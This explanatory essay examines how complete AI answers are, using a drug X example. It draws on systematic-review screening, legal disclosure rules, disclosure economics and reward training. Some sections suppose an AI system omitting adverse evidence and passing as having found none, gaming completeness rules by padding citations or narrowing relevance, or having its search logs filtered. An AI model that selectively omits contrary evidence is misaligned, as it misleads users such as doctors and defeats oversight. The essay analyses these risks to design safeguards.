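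With a rejection rate of 36.6%, a person checking the corpus on drug X would still have to read about 6,300 irrelevant passages. The prompts with the best F1 scores rejected more of the irrelevant papers (66.1%) but found only 72.2% of the relevant ones. F1 is a poor target for a review because it gives equal weight to precision and recall. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (2025) argues that losing a relevant study is generally worse than reading an irrelevant one. All these tests concern medicine or health economics, and Huotala and colleagues found that models missed far more relevant papers when screening software engineering research.

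Most of this evidence is also about screening, not searching. A model that screens 1,200 records without a mistake can't recover a trial that the search missed. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a model read a database's records directly instead of filtering them by keywords. That would avoid errors in search strategies, but the model would have to read far more records, and it still couldn't find anything outside the database.

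Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence accept the use of AI in reviews on certain conditions. Their joint policy is set out in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). Review authors remain responsible for the whole review, people must oversee the AI, and authors must show that it won't compromise the quality of the work. If AI makes or suggests a judgment, such as whether a study is eligible, authors must report the system's name, its version and the date they used it. They must also explain what the AI did, cite evidence that it works for that purpose, and disclose its limitations and any financial interest they have in it.

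The statement sets no minimum recall, so reviewers have to decide what is adequate for their own review and may need to test the system on some of their own material first. One suggestion is to use the system as a second screener in rapid reviews, where one person often works alone. Gartlehner and colleagues measured a 13% risk that a lone screener misses a relevant study. The suggestion seems sensible, since a model that makes different mistakes from a person can catch some of that person's omissions without making the final decision.

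### What an AI answer could borrow

Much of a systematic review's procedure is record-keeping, which software can do with little effort. An AI system could state its criteria before it searched, save every query and its date, and count the passages that remained at each stage. It could group passages that report the same trial. It could also list the passages that nearly met the criteria, with a reason for leaving each one out. For the original answer about drug X, such a record would show whether the system had retrieved the 15 missing passages and rejected them or had never found them.

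A second screener is harder to imitate, because a second run of the same model would probably repeat many of the first run's mistakes, and a person can't screen 1,000 abstracts while the doctor waits. The University of Newcastle library's *Develop a search strategy* gives a conservative reading rate of 60 to 120 abstracts an hour, so 1,000 abstracts would take each screener 8 to 17 hours.

Fixed criteria also need a fixed question. Reviewers can spend weeks defining the patients, the treatment and the outcome, but a user may ask an AI system whether drug X is "any good", then ask about children, then about side effects. Each question has a different set of relevant passages, so a system that reused its first search for the whole conversation would miss evidence. Searching again for each question would be more thorough but slower.

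Cumpston and colleagues acknowledge that a full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol. An AI system can't write to researchers about unpublished trials and get their replies within minutes. But slow reviews can miss recent trials. *Searching and reporting in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews*, which covers reviews published between 2017 and March 2024, found an average delay of about 20 months between the last search and publication. A quick AI answer can include trials published during that delay, even one from last week.

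Medicine also has an unusually well-organized literature. Specialists assign subject headings to papers, CENTRAL gathers reports of trials, and registers record many trials before anyone knows the results. For most other subjects, an AI system would have to search the open web or a general library. If someone asked it about the effects of rent control, no register would list the studies researchers had started but never published, so neither the system nor the user could count the missing studies.

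## What must parties to a lawsuit disclose?

A court can force a drug company to respond to a request for unpublished results, whereas Cochrane's reviewers can only ask. In England and the United States, each side in a civil lawsuit has to give the other relevant documents from its own files, including those that harm its case. English lawyers call this disclosure, and American lawyers call it discovery. Privileged documents, such as confidential advice from a lawyer, are exempt.

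Suppose a health insurer sues the maker of drug X, arguing that the company falsely claimed the drug reduces relapse. The company has 10,000 documents, and 20 are relevant. Of those, 14 support the company's claim and 6 count against it. The managers responsible for the drug know about 2 of those 6. How many documents the company must hand over depends on the court and, in England, on the year.

### England's retreat from near-total disclosure

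The broadest English rule comes from an 1882 dispute over a contract to sell guano. In *Compagnie Financiere du Pacifique v Peruvian Guano Co*, Lord Justice Brett held that a party must disclose any document that might contain information that could, "either directly or indirectly", help the other side's case or damage the party's own. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Reforming the Rules of General Discovery* quotes Brett's wish to make the rule "as large as we can". The duty also covered documents that could start a "train of inquiry" leading to useful evidence.

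This test works well for combinations of documents. The notice about faulty batches of drug X doesn't mention relapse, and neither does a list of the batches used in each trial. The company would still have to disclose both, because each could lead the insurer to the other. But the test has no obvious limit, since almost any document might lead to another.

By the 1990s, the cost of this breadth had become a common complaint. Lord Woolf, a senior judge who led an inquiry into the civil courts, wanted a less adversarial system. A University of Warwick paper on the inquiry lists excessive discovery among the problems and describes it as a weapon that stronger parties often used against weaker ones. An article in the Law Gazette attributes part of the trouble to Brett's test. The Australian Law Reform Commission also reported that almost all studies of litigation single out discovery as the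 procedure that is most costly and most open to abuse.

England replaced the test in 1999 with "standard disclosure". Under Part 31 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party discloses the documents it relies on and those that help or harm either side's case. It no longer has to disclose documents that merely lead to others. It has to make only a reasonable search, and what is reasonable depends on the number of documents, the complexity of the case, the cost of retrieval and the likely importance of what the search would find. The law firm CMS said the change meant that parties no longer had to search every box and file.

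Part 31 also requires a disclosure statement. In it, the party describes the extent of its search and certifies that, to the best of its knowledge, it has carried out its duty to disclose. It must name any category of documents that it decided would be unreasonable to search. A party need disclose only one copy of a document unless another copy has a significant alteration or marking. For drug X, standard disclosure would cover all 20 relevant documents if a reasonable search found them.

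The narrower rule didn't solve the problem of volume. Morrey-Jones and Murphy say in *Counsel* magazine that the amount of disclosure was still "high and climbing" when another judge, Lord Justice Jackson, reviewed the costs of litigation. Judges in most larger cases now choose from a range of orders instead, from no disclosure to something close to the 1882 test.

The Business and Property Courts, which hear many of England's large commercial cases, go further. Since October 2022, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD* has required every party to disclose its "known adverse documents", whether or not the court orders any other disclosure. A document is adverse if it contradicts or materially damages the party's own version of events, or supports the opponent's. It is known if the party is aware of it without searching further. A company counts as aware if anyone responsible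 for the events, or for running the lawsuit, is aware. It must also take reasonable steps to check with people who held such responsibility and have since left. A party that knows an adverse document exists but can't locate it must say so.

When a party sets out its case in writing, it must also provide the key documents it relied on and those the other side needs to understand that case, unless the parties agree to skip this step. Any further disclosure requires the court's approval. The court can choose from five disclosure models and apply different ones to different issues. All five require a party to disclose documents it knows are adverse to its case.

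| Model | What else the party must disclose | What the maker of drug X would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | The 2 contrary documents its managers know about |
| B | Key documents it relied on, and those the other side needs to understand the case | Those 2 and perhaps 4 favorable ones |
| C | Particular documents or narrow classes of documents | Those 2 and, for example, its reports to the regulator |
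| D | Documents likely to help or harm either side, after a reasonable search | Up to 20 |
| E | The same as D, plus documents that may lead to others | Up to 20, the notice about faulty batches and the list of batches |

Model E preserves the train of inquiry, but courts may order it only in exceptional cases. For the other search-based models, C and D, the party that wants the documents must show that its request is reasonable and proportionate. Parties must also make reasonable efforts not to hand over irrelevant documents, so a company can't simply send the insurer all 10,000.

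Under Model A, if the parties had agreed to skip the initial exchange of key documents, the company could comply fully by disclosing 2 of the 20 relevant documents. Its recall would be 10% overall and 33% for the documents that contradict its claim, which would fail a completeness requirement. But the insurer would learn from the 2 documents that some of the evidence contradicts the company's claim, while the doctor could not learn of any contrary evidence from the four accurate citations in the answer about drug X.

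### Proportionality and certification in the United States

The initial disclosure duty in American federal courts is weaker in one respect. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, requires each party to identify or provide, without being asked, the documents it may use to support its own case. The maker of drug X could therefore begin by disclosing 4 favorable documents and none of the 6 contrary ones.

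The insurer then has to request the rest. Rule 26(b)(1) entitles it to anything unprivileged that is relevant to a claim or defense and "proportional to the needs of the case". To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the documents would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. EDRM's *Rule 26* shows that a 2015 amendment made proportionality part of the definition of what a party can request.

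Under the proportionality requirement, how much a party must search depends on the size of the dispute. Suppose reading the company's documents takes 167 hours at $100 an hour, or about $17,000. A judge might well order this in a $50 million lawsuit but refuse to in a $50,000 one, even though the same 20 documents would be relevant in both. Rule 26 also requires courts to limit requests that are unreasonably cumulative or duplicative.

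Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer, or a party without a lawyer, to sign each disclosure and each response to a request. The signature on an automatic disclosure certifies that it is "complete and correct as of the time it is made", to the best of the signer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. The signature on a response instead certifies that the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. But Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery*, point out that Rule 37 treats an incomplete response as a failure to respond. They see a tension in the rules between completeness and cost.

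A party that later learns its disclosure was materially incomplete must correct it. If it withholds a document as privileged, it must describe the document well enough for the other side to assess that claim. The other side therefore learns that the document exists, even if it never gets to read it.

Signing that a reasonable inquiry was made is much easier than guaranteeing that nothing is missing. But the signature's value depends on whether the signer can tell a good search from a bad one, and the best-known study of legal searching found that experienced lawyers could not.

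### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested an IBM search system called STAIRS on almost 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, for the defense of a large corporate lawsuit. The two principal defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into keyword searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. Searching on each request ended only when a lawyer stated in writing that he or she believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

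To find out what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron took random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain more relevant documents. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing that they came from outside their own search results. On the 40 requests used for scoring, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%, with recall ranging from 2.8% to 78.7%. The 20% figure is an upper limit, because the samples didn't cover the whole collection.

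The searches failed mainly because the lawyers and paralegals couldn't predict the words other people had used. One request concerned an accident. Critics of what had happened called it an "accident", but those who were involved and perhaps at fault tended to call it a "difficulty" or an "unfortunate situation", so a search for "accident" would tend to miss their documents. In another case, Blair and Maron followed one device through the files under five different names, and stopped after 40 hours only because they had run out of time.

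Adding search terms to keep the results manageable made recall worse. Blair and Maron give an example with two words. The searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of the first word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. The figures for the second word are 50% and 60%. If these chances are independent, the probability that a search requiring both words finds the document is:

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12.6%

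With five words and a probability of 50% at every step, it falls to about 0.1%. Searches with four or five required terms were not uncommon in the study.

The lawyers didn't notice because they saw only the documents that the searches returned, and about four-fifths of those were relevant. They were excellent at recognizing relevant documents, and when Blair and Maron gave them some documents a second time, the lawyers' judgments were almost perfectly consistent. But they couldn't recall the contents of 350,000 pages well enough to know what was missing. Four decades later, Chen and colleagues found the same gap between judging items and listing them in language models.

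The computer scientist Gerard Salton objected that the searchers could have raised recall by using broader searches or the system's ranking feature, although they would have had to read more irrelevant documents. He may have been right, but people who believe they already have 75% of the relevant documents have little reason to do that extra reading. The study is also small, and the software is obsolete. However, Grossman and Cormack cite a 2009 experiment by Dostert and Kelly that found similar overconfidence. Most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7%.

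### Computer-assisted review

For many years, the main alternative to keyword searching was to have people read everything, which is less reliable than it sounds. Grossman and Cormack describe a study by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot that used documents from a government review of the Verizon-MCI merger. Two teams of professional reviewers independently judged the same 5,000 documents, and the sets they marked relevant overlapped by only 28.1%. After a senior lawyer settled the disagreements, the teams' recall was 77.1% and 83.6%. Measured against the documents the company had originally produced, it was 48.8% and 52.9%.

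In technology-assisted review, people judge a small share of the documents and software uses their judgments to classify the rest. Grossman and Cormack tested it with data from a TREC exercise based on 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. The organizers wrote seven mock requests for documents. Two teams used technology-assisted methods, and the study compared five of their results with what the exercise's assessors would have achieved by reading the entire collection. The assessors were law students and lawyers who worked for document-review companies.

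The technology-assisted reviews had an average recall of 76.7%, compared with 59.3% for the human reviews. Precision was 84.7%, compared with 31.7%. Only the difference in precision was statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that the software reduces irrelevant material than that it finds more relevant documents. According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, the technology-assisted reviews required people to read only 1.9% of the documents on average. Only 4% of the relevant documents that the human reviewers missed were debatable, so most of the misses were mistakes rather than differences of opinion.

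Cormack had worked on one of the two systems, and the results don't show that every product is as good. Still, they undermined the belief that having a person read every document is the safest way to comply.

Courts soon accepted the method. In *Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Judge Andrew Peck cited the study when he approved the method's use. According to a passage from Grossman and Cormack in *Selected Court Citations*, his standard was that a review method should have higher recall and precision than another method, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. This standard doesn't require either method to find everything.

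The protocol in that case covered about 3 million emails. After seven rounds of training the software, the defendant's lawyers were to read a random sample of 2,399 documents it had rejected. They also had to show the other side all the non-privileged documents they had used for training and checking, including irrelevant ones. Under the elusion test, even if the sample contained no relevant documents, the software could still have missed more than 3,000. Showing the other side the training and checking documents was arguably the better safeguard, because it let them challenge the lawyers' idea of relevance before it affected millions of decisions.

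A 2018 order in a federal antitrust case about the price of chicken was more explicit about recall. Grossman was the special master, an expert the court appointed to supervise part of the case. The order required reviewers to judge a validation sample without knowing how the earlier review had classified each document. It treated an estimated recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one, because the importance of the missed documents also matters. If the maker of drug X found 15 of its 20 documents, its recall would be 75%, but under the order's approach, missing 5 of the 6 contrary reports would be more serious than missing 5 repetitive ones.

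England allows similar checks. Under Practice Direction 57AD, judges can order the parties to use particular software or to sample their data. The Ministry of Justice defines technology-assisted review broadly enough to include review by language models. The models' recall varied widely in research screening, so a lawyer using one would need to test it on the documents in the case.

Recall can also be measured only up to a point, partly because competent assessors disagree about relevance. The organizers of the 2011 TREC legal exercise, quoted by CloudNine, concluded that several technology-assisted reviews had scored about as high on recall as existing methods could reasonably measure.

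### Adverse authority and the rest of a quotation

Two other legal duties resemble a completeness requirement but cover much less.

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(a)(2) concerns law, not evidence. A lawyer may not knowingly fail to tell the court about legal authority from the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to the client's position, if the opposing lawyer hasn't disclosed it. Suppose the company's lawyer argues that an insurer can't bring this kind of lawsuit, and knows that the state's highest court decided otherwise last year. The lawyer must cite that decision, but may still argue that it was wrong or that the facts were different. The rule doesn't require the lawyer to cite decisions from other states or decisions the lawyer doesn't know about.

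This duty would be easy to satisfy in most cases because it usually involves a few public decisions. It also protects the court more than the opponent, because a judge who relied on an overruled decision or an incomplete account of the law could set a bad precedent that affects people who had no part in the case.

Rule 106 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, often called the rule of completeness, concerns misleading extracts. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require the introduction of any other part, or any related statement, that the court should in fairness consider at the same time. Suppose the company quotes a trial report as saying "Drug X reduced relapse" when the sentence continues "in the first month, but not after a year". The insurer could use Rule 106 to introduce the rest of the sentence, but not to introduce 6 unrelated trials just because they reached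 a different result.

Despite its name, the rule of completeness would do little about the original answer on drug X, because each of the answer's four citations could include the full context and still come from the favorable side of the evidence. Rule 106 would instead help with citations that distort their own sources.

### Who enforces the duty

Disclosure works as well as it does partly because an opponent benefits from finding what is missing. The insurer can't read the company's files, but the documents it receives may point to others, as when an email mentions an attached trial report that the insurer didn't receive. In the Business and Property Courts, a party can request a document mentioned in a witness statement or expert's report. If the insurer shows that disclosure may have been inadequate, the judge can order further searches or require a witness statement explaining what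 happened.

Sanctions give the company a reason to comply before anyone catches it. Under Rule 26(g), an American court must impose a sanction if a certification breaks the rule without substantial justification. English courts can order a party to pay costs, and someone who signs a false disclosure certificate without honestly believing it can face contempt proceedings. English rules also stop a party from relying on a document it failed to disclose unless the court gives permission. This encourages a company to disclose favorable documents on time, but it doesn't deter the company from hiding harmful ones, which it never wanted to use.

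Before a search begins, an English judge can also decide which issues matter, which files the company must search and what dates the search must cover. Reasonable people might choose different limits, but once the judge has chosen, both sides know what the company must do to comply.

An ordinary AI answer has none of these safeguards. The doctor asking about drug X would want to know about the 6 contrary passages, but has no particular reason to suspect they exist and little time to look. Venkit and colleagues found that users checked least when an answer was likely to agree with them. The drug's maker has a motive to complain if an answer omits favorable trials, but not if it omits unfavorable ones. Nobody certifies that the search was reasonable, and no judge decides which passages were relevant. A harmed patient could perhaps sue the developer and gain the powers of an opposing party,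 but only after the doctor had prescribed the drug.

Enforcement also has limits that harsher penalties wouldn't remove. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study were looking for evidence to defend their own client, so they had every reason to search well, and they still missed at least four-fifths of the relevant documents on average. Penalties can discourage a party from hiding a document it knows about, but they are much less useful when an honest person, or an AI system, has run a poor search without realizing it.

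An AI system would be easier to supervise than a company in one respect. To establish which adverse documents a company knew about, its lawyers have to question managers and former employees, whose memories may be wrong or self-serving. For an AI system, a search log could show this without testimony.

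## What could a completeness rule for AI answers require?

A regulator, a hospital or an AI developer could write a completeness rule in at least four ways. The rule could require an answer to:

- cite every relevant passage in the corpus
- reach a stated recall, with a stated level of confidence, in a named corpus
- follow a set search procedure and publish the details
- disclose every adverse passage that the system retrieved, meaning every passage that counts against its conclusion

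For drug X, these rules differ greatly in how much a checker has to read and how much contrary evidence an answer could omit and still comply.

| Rule | What a checker has to read | Most contrary passages a complying answer could omit |
|---|---|---|
| Cite every relevant passage | The rest of the corpus | 0 of 6 |
| Reach 80% recall with 95% confidence | A sample of about 3,920 passages | 4 of 6 |
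| Publish the search | The record of the search | 6 of 6 |
| Disclose adverse passages retrieved | The passages the system retrieved | 6 of 6, if it retrieved none of them |

### Citing every relevant passage

Under the strictest rule, the original answer would need 16 more citations, 10 for the claim and 6 against it. Finding one missing trial would prove a breach, but confirming compliance would mean reading the rest of the corpus. Assessors disagree about relevance so often that almost any answer would break the rule in at least one assessor's opinion, which would give the enforcer a lot of discretion over whom to punish.

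The rule also doesn't cover how the answer is worded. A system could comply by writing "Many researchers have studied drug X", attaching all 20 citations to that sentence, and then adding "Drug X reduces relapse". A doctor who didn't open the links would learn no more than from the original answer. To prevent this, the rule would have to require the system to state how many passages support the claim and how many contradict it.

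### Reaching a stated recall

A recall target allows for some unavoidable omissions. The checker needs access to the corpus and someone to judge the relevance of a random sample of the uncited passages. The original answer, with a recall of 20%, would fail any reasonable target.

An answer that cites 16 of 20 relevant passages meets an 80% target, even if it cites all 14 favorable passages and only 2 of the 6 contrary ones. Its developer would struggle to prove compliance by sampling, however. The checker would need to sample about 4,500 passages without finding a relevant one that the answer left out, and with 4 such passages remaining, that would happen only about 9% of the time. Developers would therefore have to aim well above the target, but they could still choose which side's passages to omit.

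A separate target for contrary passages would fix this, but a checker would have to read more. If an answer cites all 6 contrary passages, showing a recall of at least 80% for that side means ruling out 2 or more misses. That takes a clean sample of about 7,750 passages instead of 3,920. The required sample grows as contrary evidence gets scarcer.

The choice of corpus is another loophole. A system could name the manufacturer's own publications as its corpus and reach 100%.

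### Publishing the search

Under this rule, an answer would come with a search record like that of a systematic review. A checker could rerun the queries and dispute the exclusions without reading the whole corpus. The record would show if the system had searched only for "drug X reduces relapse", or had rejected all 6 contrary passages for the same doubtful reason.

A system could evade the rule by running several searches and publishing only the one with the most favorable results. Software that records every query automatically would prevent this, but the logs that AI companies have supplied are less complete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compared the relevant pages that models visited with the pages they cited. It reports that most providers appear to filter their logs to show only relevant pages, and that OpenAI seemed to return only some of those. It also found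 that 7% of citations by GPT-4o models were to pages missing from the logs. An outside checker couldn't tell whether OpenAI had trimmed the logs too heavily or the models had cited pages from memory.

A search can be poor even if its record is complete. A system that ran one careless query and published it would comply, and most readers wouldn't recognize that the query was careless.

### Disclosing adverse passages that the system retrieved

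A completeness rule could require a system to cite every relevant passage it retrieved. This resembles the English duty to disclose known adverse documents. It targets the least excusable omission, in which a system finds contrary evidence and leaves it out. The checker needs the full retrieval log but judges only the passages in it. Judging 100 passages takes under two hours.

A rule that requires a system to disclose only the adverse passages it finds rewards searching less. A system that stopped searching after finding 4 favorable passages would have nothing adverse to disclose. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) analyzes the same problem for companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are.

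Suppose a company would earn $100 million if buyers knew its product was safe, $20 million if they knew it was dangerous, and $60 million if they knew that nobody had tested it. The two test results are equally likely. If the company must disclose the result, testing earns it $60 million on average, the same as not testing, so even a cheap test isn't worth buying. If disclosure is voluntary, the company can keep quiet about a bad result. Buyers will be suspicious of silence, so suppose a silent company earns $50 million whether or not it has tested. A company that tests then earns $75 million on average, so it would pay up to $25 million for the test.

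In the full model, companies still have some reason to test under mandatory disclosure because they can adjust their prices to what they learn. But they test less than they would if they could hide bad results. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on whether the extra good news that companies find and reveal under voluntary disclosure outweighs the bad news they hide.

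They also point out that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate how much companies test. In practice, regulation controls testing only in part. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A rule for AI could similarly require a minimum search, including some queries for evidence against the conclusion, and disclosure of any adverse passages the search returned. A developer might still write weak queries, but those queries would appear in the published record.

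### Objections to a rule

The work involved is a serious objection to any rule that requires reading much of the corpus. Nobody would spend 65 hours sampling passages to check the answer to a casual question about drug X. Courts require more searching when more is at stake, and a rule could likewise apply only to certain uses, such as medical products sold to hospitals. Checkers could also audit a random selection of answers, which would give developers a reason to make every answer complete, since they wouldn't know which ones would be checked. Disclosing adverse passages that the system has already retrieved should take little extra work.

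A system might also comply by citing too much. If it cited 200 passages, including all 20 relevant ones, the doctor would have to find the 6 contrary passages among the 200. Developers already have a commercial reason to pad answers with citations. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of users' preferences between AI answers, found that users favored answers with more citations. In a statistical model of their choices, irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) helped almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claims they were attached to made no significant difference.

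*SciArena* (2025), which collected researchers' preferences between answers to scientific questions, found that the number of citations swayed these experts less than other readers and that they preferred correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 of these comparisons. When an answer's lead in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of being preferred fell by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in the diversity of its sources raised that chance by 1.8 points. These effects are small, but they support requiring answers to cite every distinct trial instead of every relevant passage. Setting a minimum citation precision would also discourage padding.

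A narrow definition of relevance can defeat any of the four rules. For example, a system could exclude short trials because most of them contradicted its answer. The economist Ying Gao observes in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) that even when disclosure is mandatory, those disclosing data have much discretion over which data are admissible. Requiring the system to set its relevance test before it searches, as reviewers do in a protocol, or to use a test written by an outside body would partly solve this problem.

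People also probably wouldn't read a long list of citations. When the Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, users clicked a link inside Google's AI summaries in 1% of visits, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*. A quick click can also falsely reassure people. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models. The links in their reports nearly always worked and usually led to relevant pages, but those pages could fail to support the specific claims nearly half the time.

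Milgrom (1981) shows in *Good News and Bad News* that if a buyer can absorb only a few pieces of data, the seller shows the most favorable ones. An AI system with 14 favorable citations and 6 contrary ones could do the same by listing 4 favorable ones first. If the order were random, the first 4 would include at least one contrary passage about 79% of the time. Stating both totals in the answer would be even simpler. The full list would still be useful to auditors, competitors and citation-checking software, even if the doctor never opened it.

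### Whether skeptical readers make a rule unnecessary

If readers treated every silence as bad news, a rule might be unnecessary. Economists call the reasoning behind this idea unraveling. Suppose drugs have a quality from 1 to 5, with each level equally likely, and every maker knows its drug's quality and can prove it:

1. If every maker stayed silent, buyers would expect the average quality, 3, so the makers of drugs rated 4 and 5 would disclose.
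2. The average among the silent makers would fall to 2, so those with a 3 would disclose.
3. The average would fall to 1.5, so those with a 2 would disclose.
4. Only makers with a 1 would stay silent, and buyers would know it.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and Milgrom credits Grossman with essentially the same proof. In Milgrom's version, a salesman may conceal data but can't misreport it. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman conceals, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything relevant. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost of disclosure changes this only if it is large enough to offset the benefits, but an extra citation takes little effort.

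But a doctor reading an AI answer can't verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", as Milgrom's buyer can. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examined why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that in Dye's model, the sender may have no evidence, and a sender with evidence can pretend to have none.

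Suppose half the drug makers have never tested their drugs and can't prove it. If makers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the silent group contains the untested half and two-fifths of the tested half:

expected quality if silent = (0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 2.6

Makers with a 1 or a 2 now gain by withholding their results and passing as untested, while those with a 3 or more still disclose. The unraveling stops partway, even though buyers reason perfectly. Similarly, an AI system that found contrary evidence about drug X and left it out can pass for one that found none. A complete retrieval log would prevent this by letting a system prove that it had retrieved nothing else.

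Unraveling also requires readers to know which side the sender favors. Buyers know what a drug company wants them to believe. But an AI system's selection may depend on how the user worded the question, as *DeepTRACE* showed with its debate questions, so the doctor wouldn't know which side the answer favored.

Ying Gao models a sender who can drop any observations from a large dataset and a reader who doesn't know how much data the sender started with. The sender's best strategy is to submit a selection that looks like a complete dataset from a more favorable situation. An AI system might similarly cite all 14 favorable passages about drug X but only 2 of the 6 contrary ones. The answer would look balanced, but the apparent share of favorable evidence would rise from 70% to 88%.

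In the model, senders with plenty of data gain from this deception. Those with little data or good results disclose everything, but the reader still suspects them. The deception fails if the reader knows how much data the sender has. This is a good reason to require AI systems to state how many relevant passages they retrieved, although a system could still understate that number by defining relevance narrowly.

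Real readers are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information and a receiver then responded. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they received repeated feedback.

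A laboratory game is much simpler than a medical question, but the result is discouraging. The doctor might never learn that the answer about drug X omitted 6 passages, and so would get little of the feedback that teaches people to be suspicious when information is left out. An article on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what missing information can mean. For AI answers, that could mean a plain statement such as "This search did not look for evidence against the claim."

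### Training models to cover the evidence

Developers can train models to cover more evidence whether or not a rule requires it. Several projects in 2025 and 2026 used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training reinforces the ones that earn the highest rewards. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, built their rewards as follows:

1. A model divides a topic into sub-questions, divides those again, and retrieves documents for each. The result is a tree with about 39 end points.
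2. The model selects about 5 of these and writes a research question and about 7 scoring criteria based on them.
3. A second model checks the question and criteria and usually revises them.
4. The model in training searches and writes reports, and a judge model scores each report against the criteria.

The total reward gives half its weight to these criteria. The rest depends on format, citations and the number of searches. Zhu and colleagues compared their model with DR Tulu, an earlier system of the same size, on 100 scientific questions:

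| Model | Coverage of expected content | Citation precision | Statement support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, before training | 42.8 | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| After imitating 200 example reports | 78.4 | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 91.5 | 72.2 |
| DR Tulu, after reinforcement learning | 89.6 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Coverage and precision rose together, so a system can improve coverage without citing carelessly. Most of the improvement came from imitating the examples, before the coverage reward had any effect.

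None of these scores measures passage recall. Zhu and colleagues adapted their citation reward from the paper *DR Tulu* (2025), which also uses "citation recall" to mean statement support. The original answer about drug X, with its four accurate citations, would score between 0.93 and 0.97 out of 1 on Zhu and colleagues' version, depending on a small bonus for how the citations are spread through the text. It would lose a little because full marks for quantity require six sources, but two more favorable passages would meet that requirement as well as two contrary ones.

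The scoring criteria could still reward contrary evidence. The instructions for building the tree call for at least one sub-question about risks or failures, which makes one-sided criteria less likely. But the model discards most of the tree's end points, and Zhu and colleagues say its purpose is "not to exhaustively enumerate every possible subtopic". A report's score doesn't fall if it omits evidence that the criteria don't mention.

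The team also tested whether the criteria could distinguish 750 reports from copies in which they had altered several facts. With ties counted as half, the original scored higher in 93.9% of cases, compared with 86.8% for criteria written from the question and a search. This is good evidence that the criteria detect false statements. The team didn't remove facts from the copies, so the test doesn't show whether the criteria detect omissions.

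*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards a different kind of coverage. Its questions require several linked facts, and the model gets more reward for each one it identifies, supports with a citation and connects to the final answer. Such training might help a model connect the notice about faulty batches of drug X to the trial that used one of them. But it only rewards evidence that leads to an expected answer, so the model gains nothing by citing evidence against that answer.

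Greater coverage can also make answers longer. *O-Researcher* (2026) describes training a model with rewards for report quality, tool use and format. Average length rose steadily during training, and the model searched more and opened many more pages. Longer reports may contain more of the evidence, but readers also have more to check.

Judge models may work against a completeness rule. Hou and colleagues found that Skywork, a model trained to supply rewards, strongly preferred answers with fewer citations. Having one standard deviation more citations than the competing answer lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 percentage points. A developer that used Skywork's preferences as a reward could train a model to leave out citations that the rule requires.

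To reward passage recall directly, a developer would need a corpus whose relevant passages are already known, such as the invented document collections of Laban and colleagues. The developer would also need to score recall separately for each side and penalize irrelevant citations.
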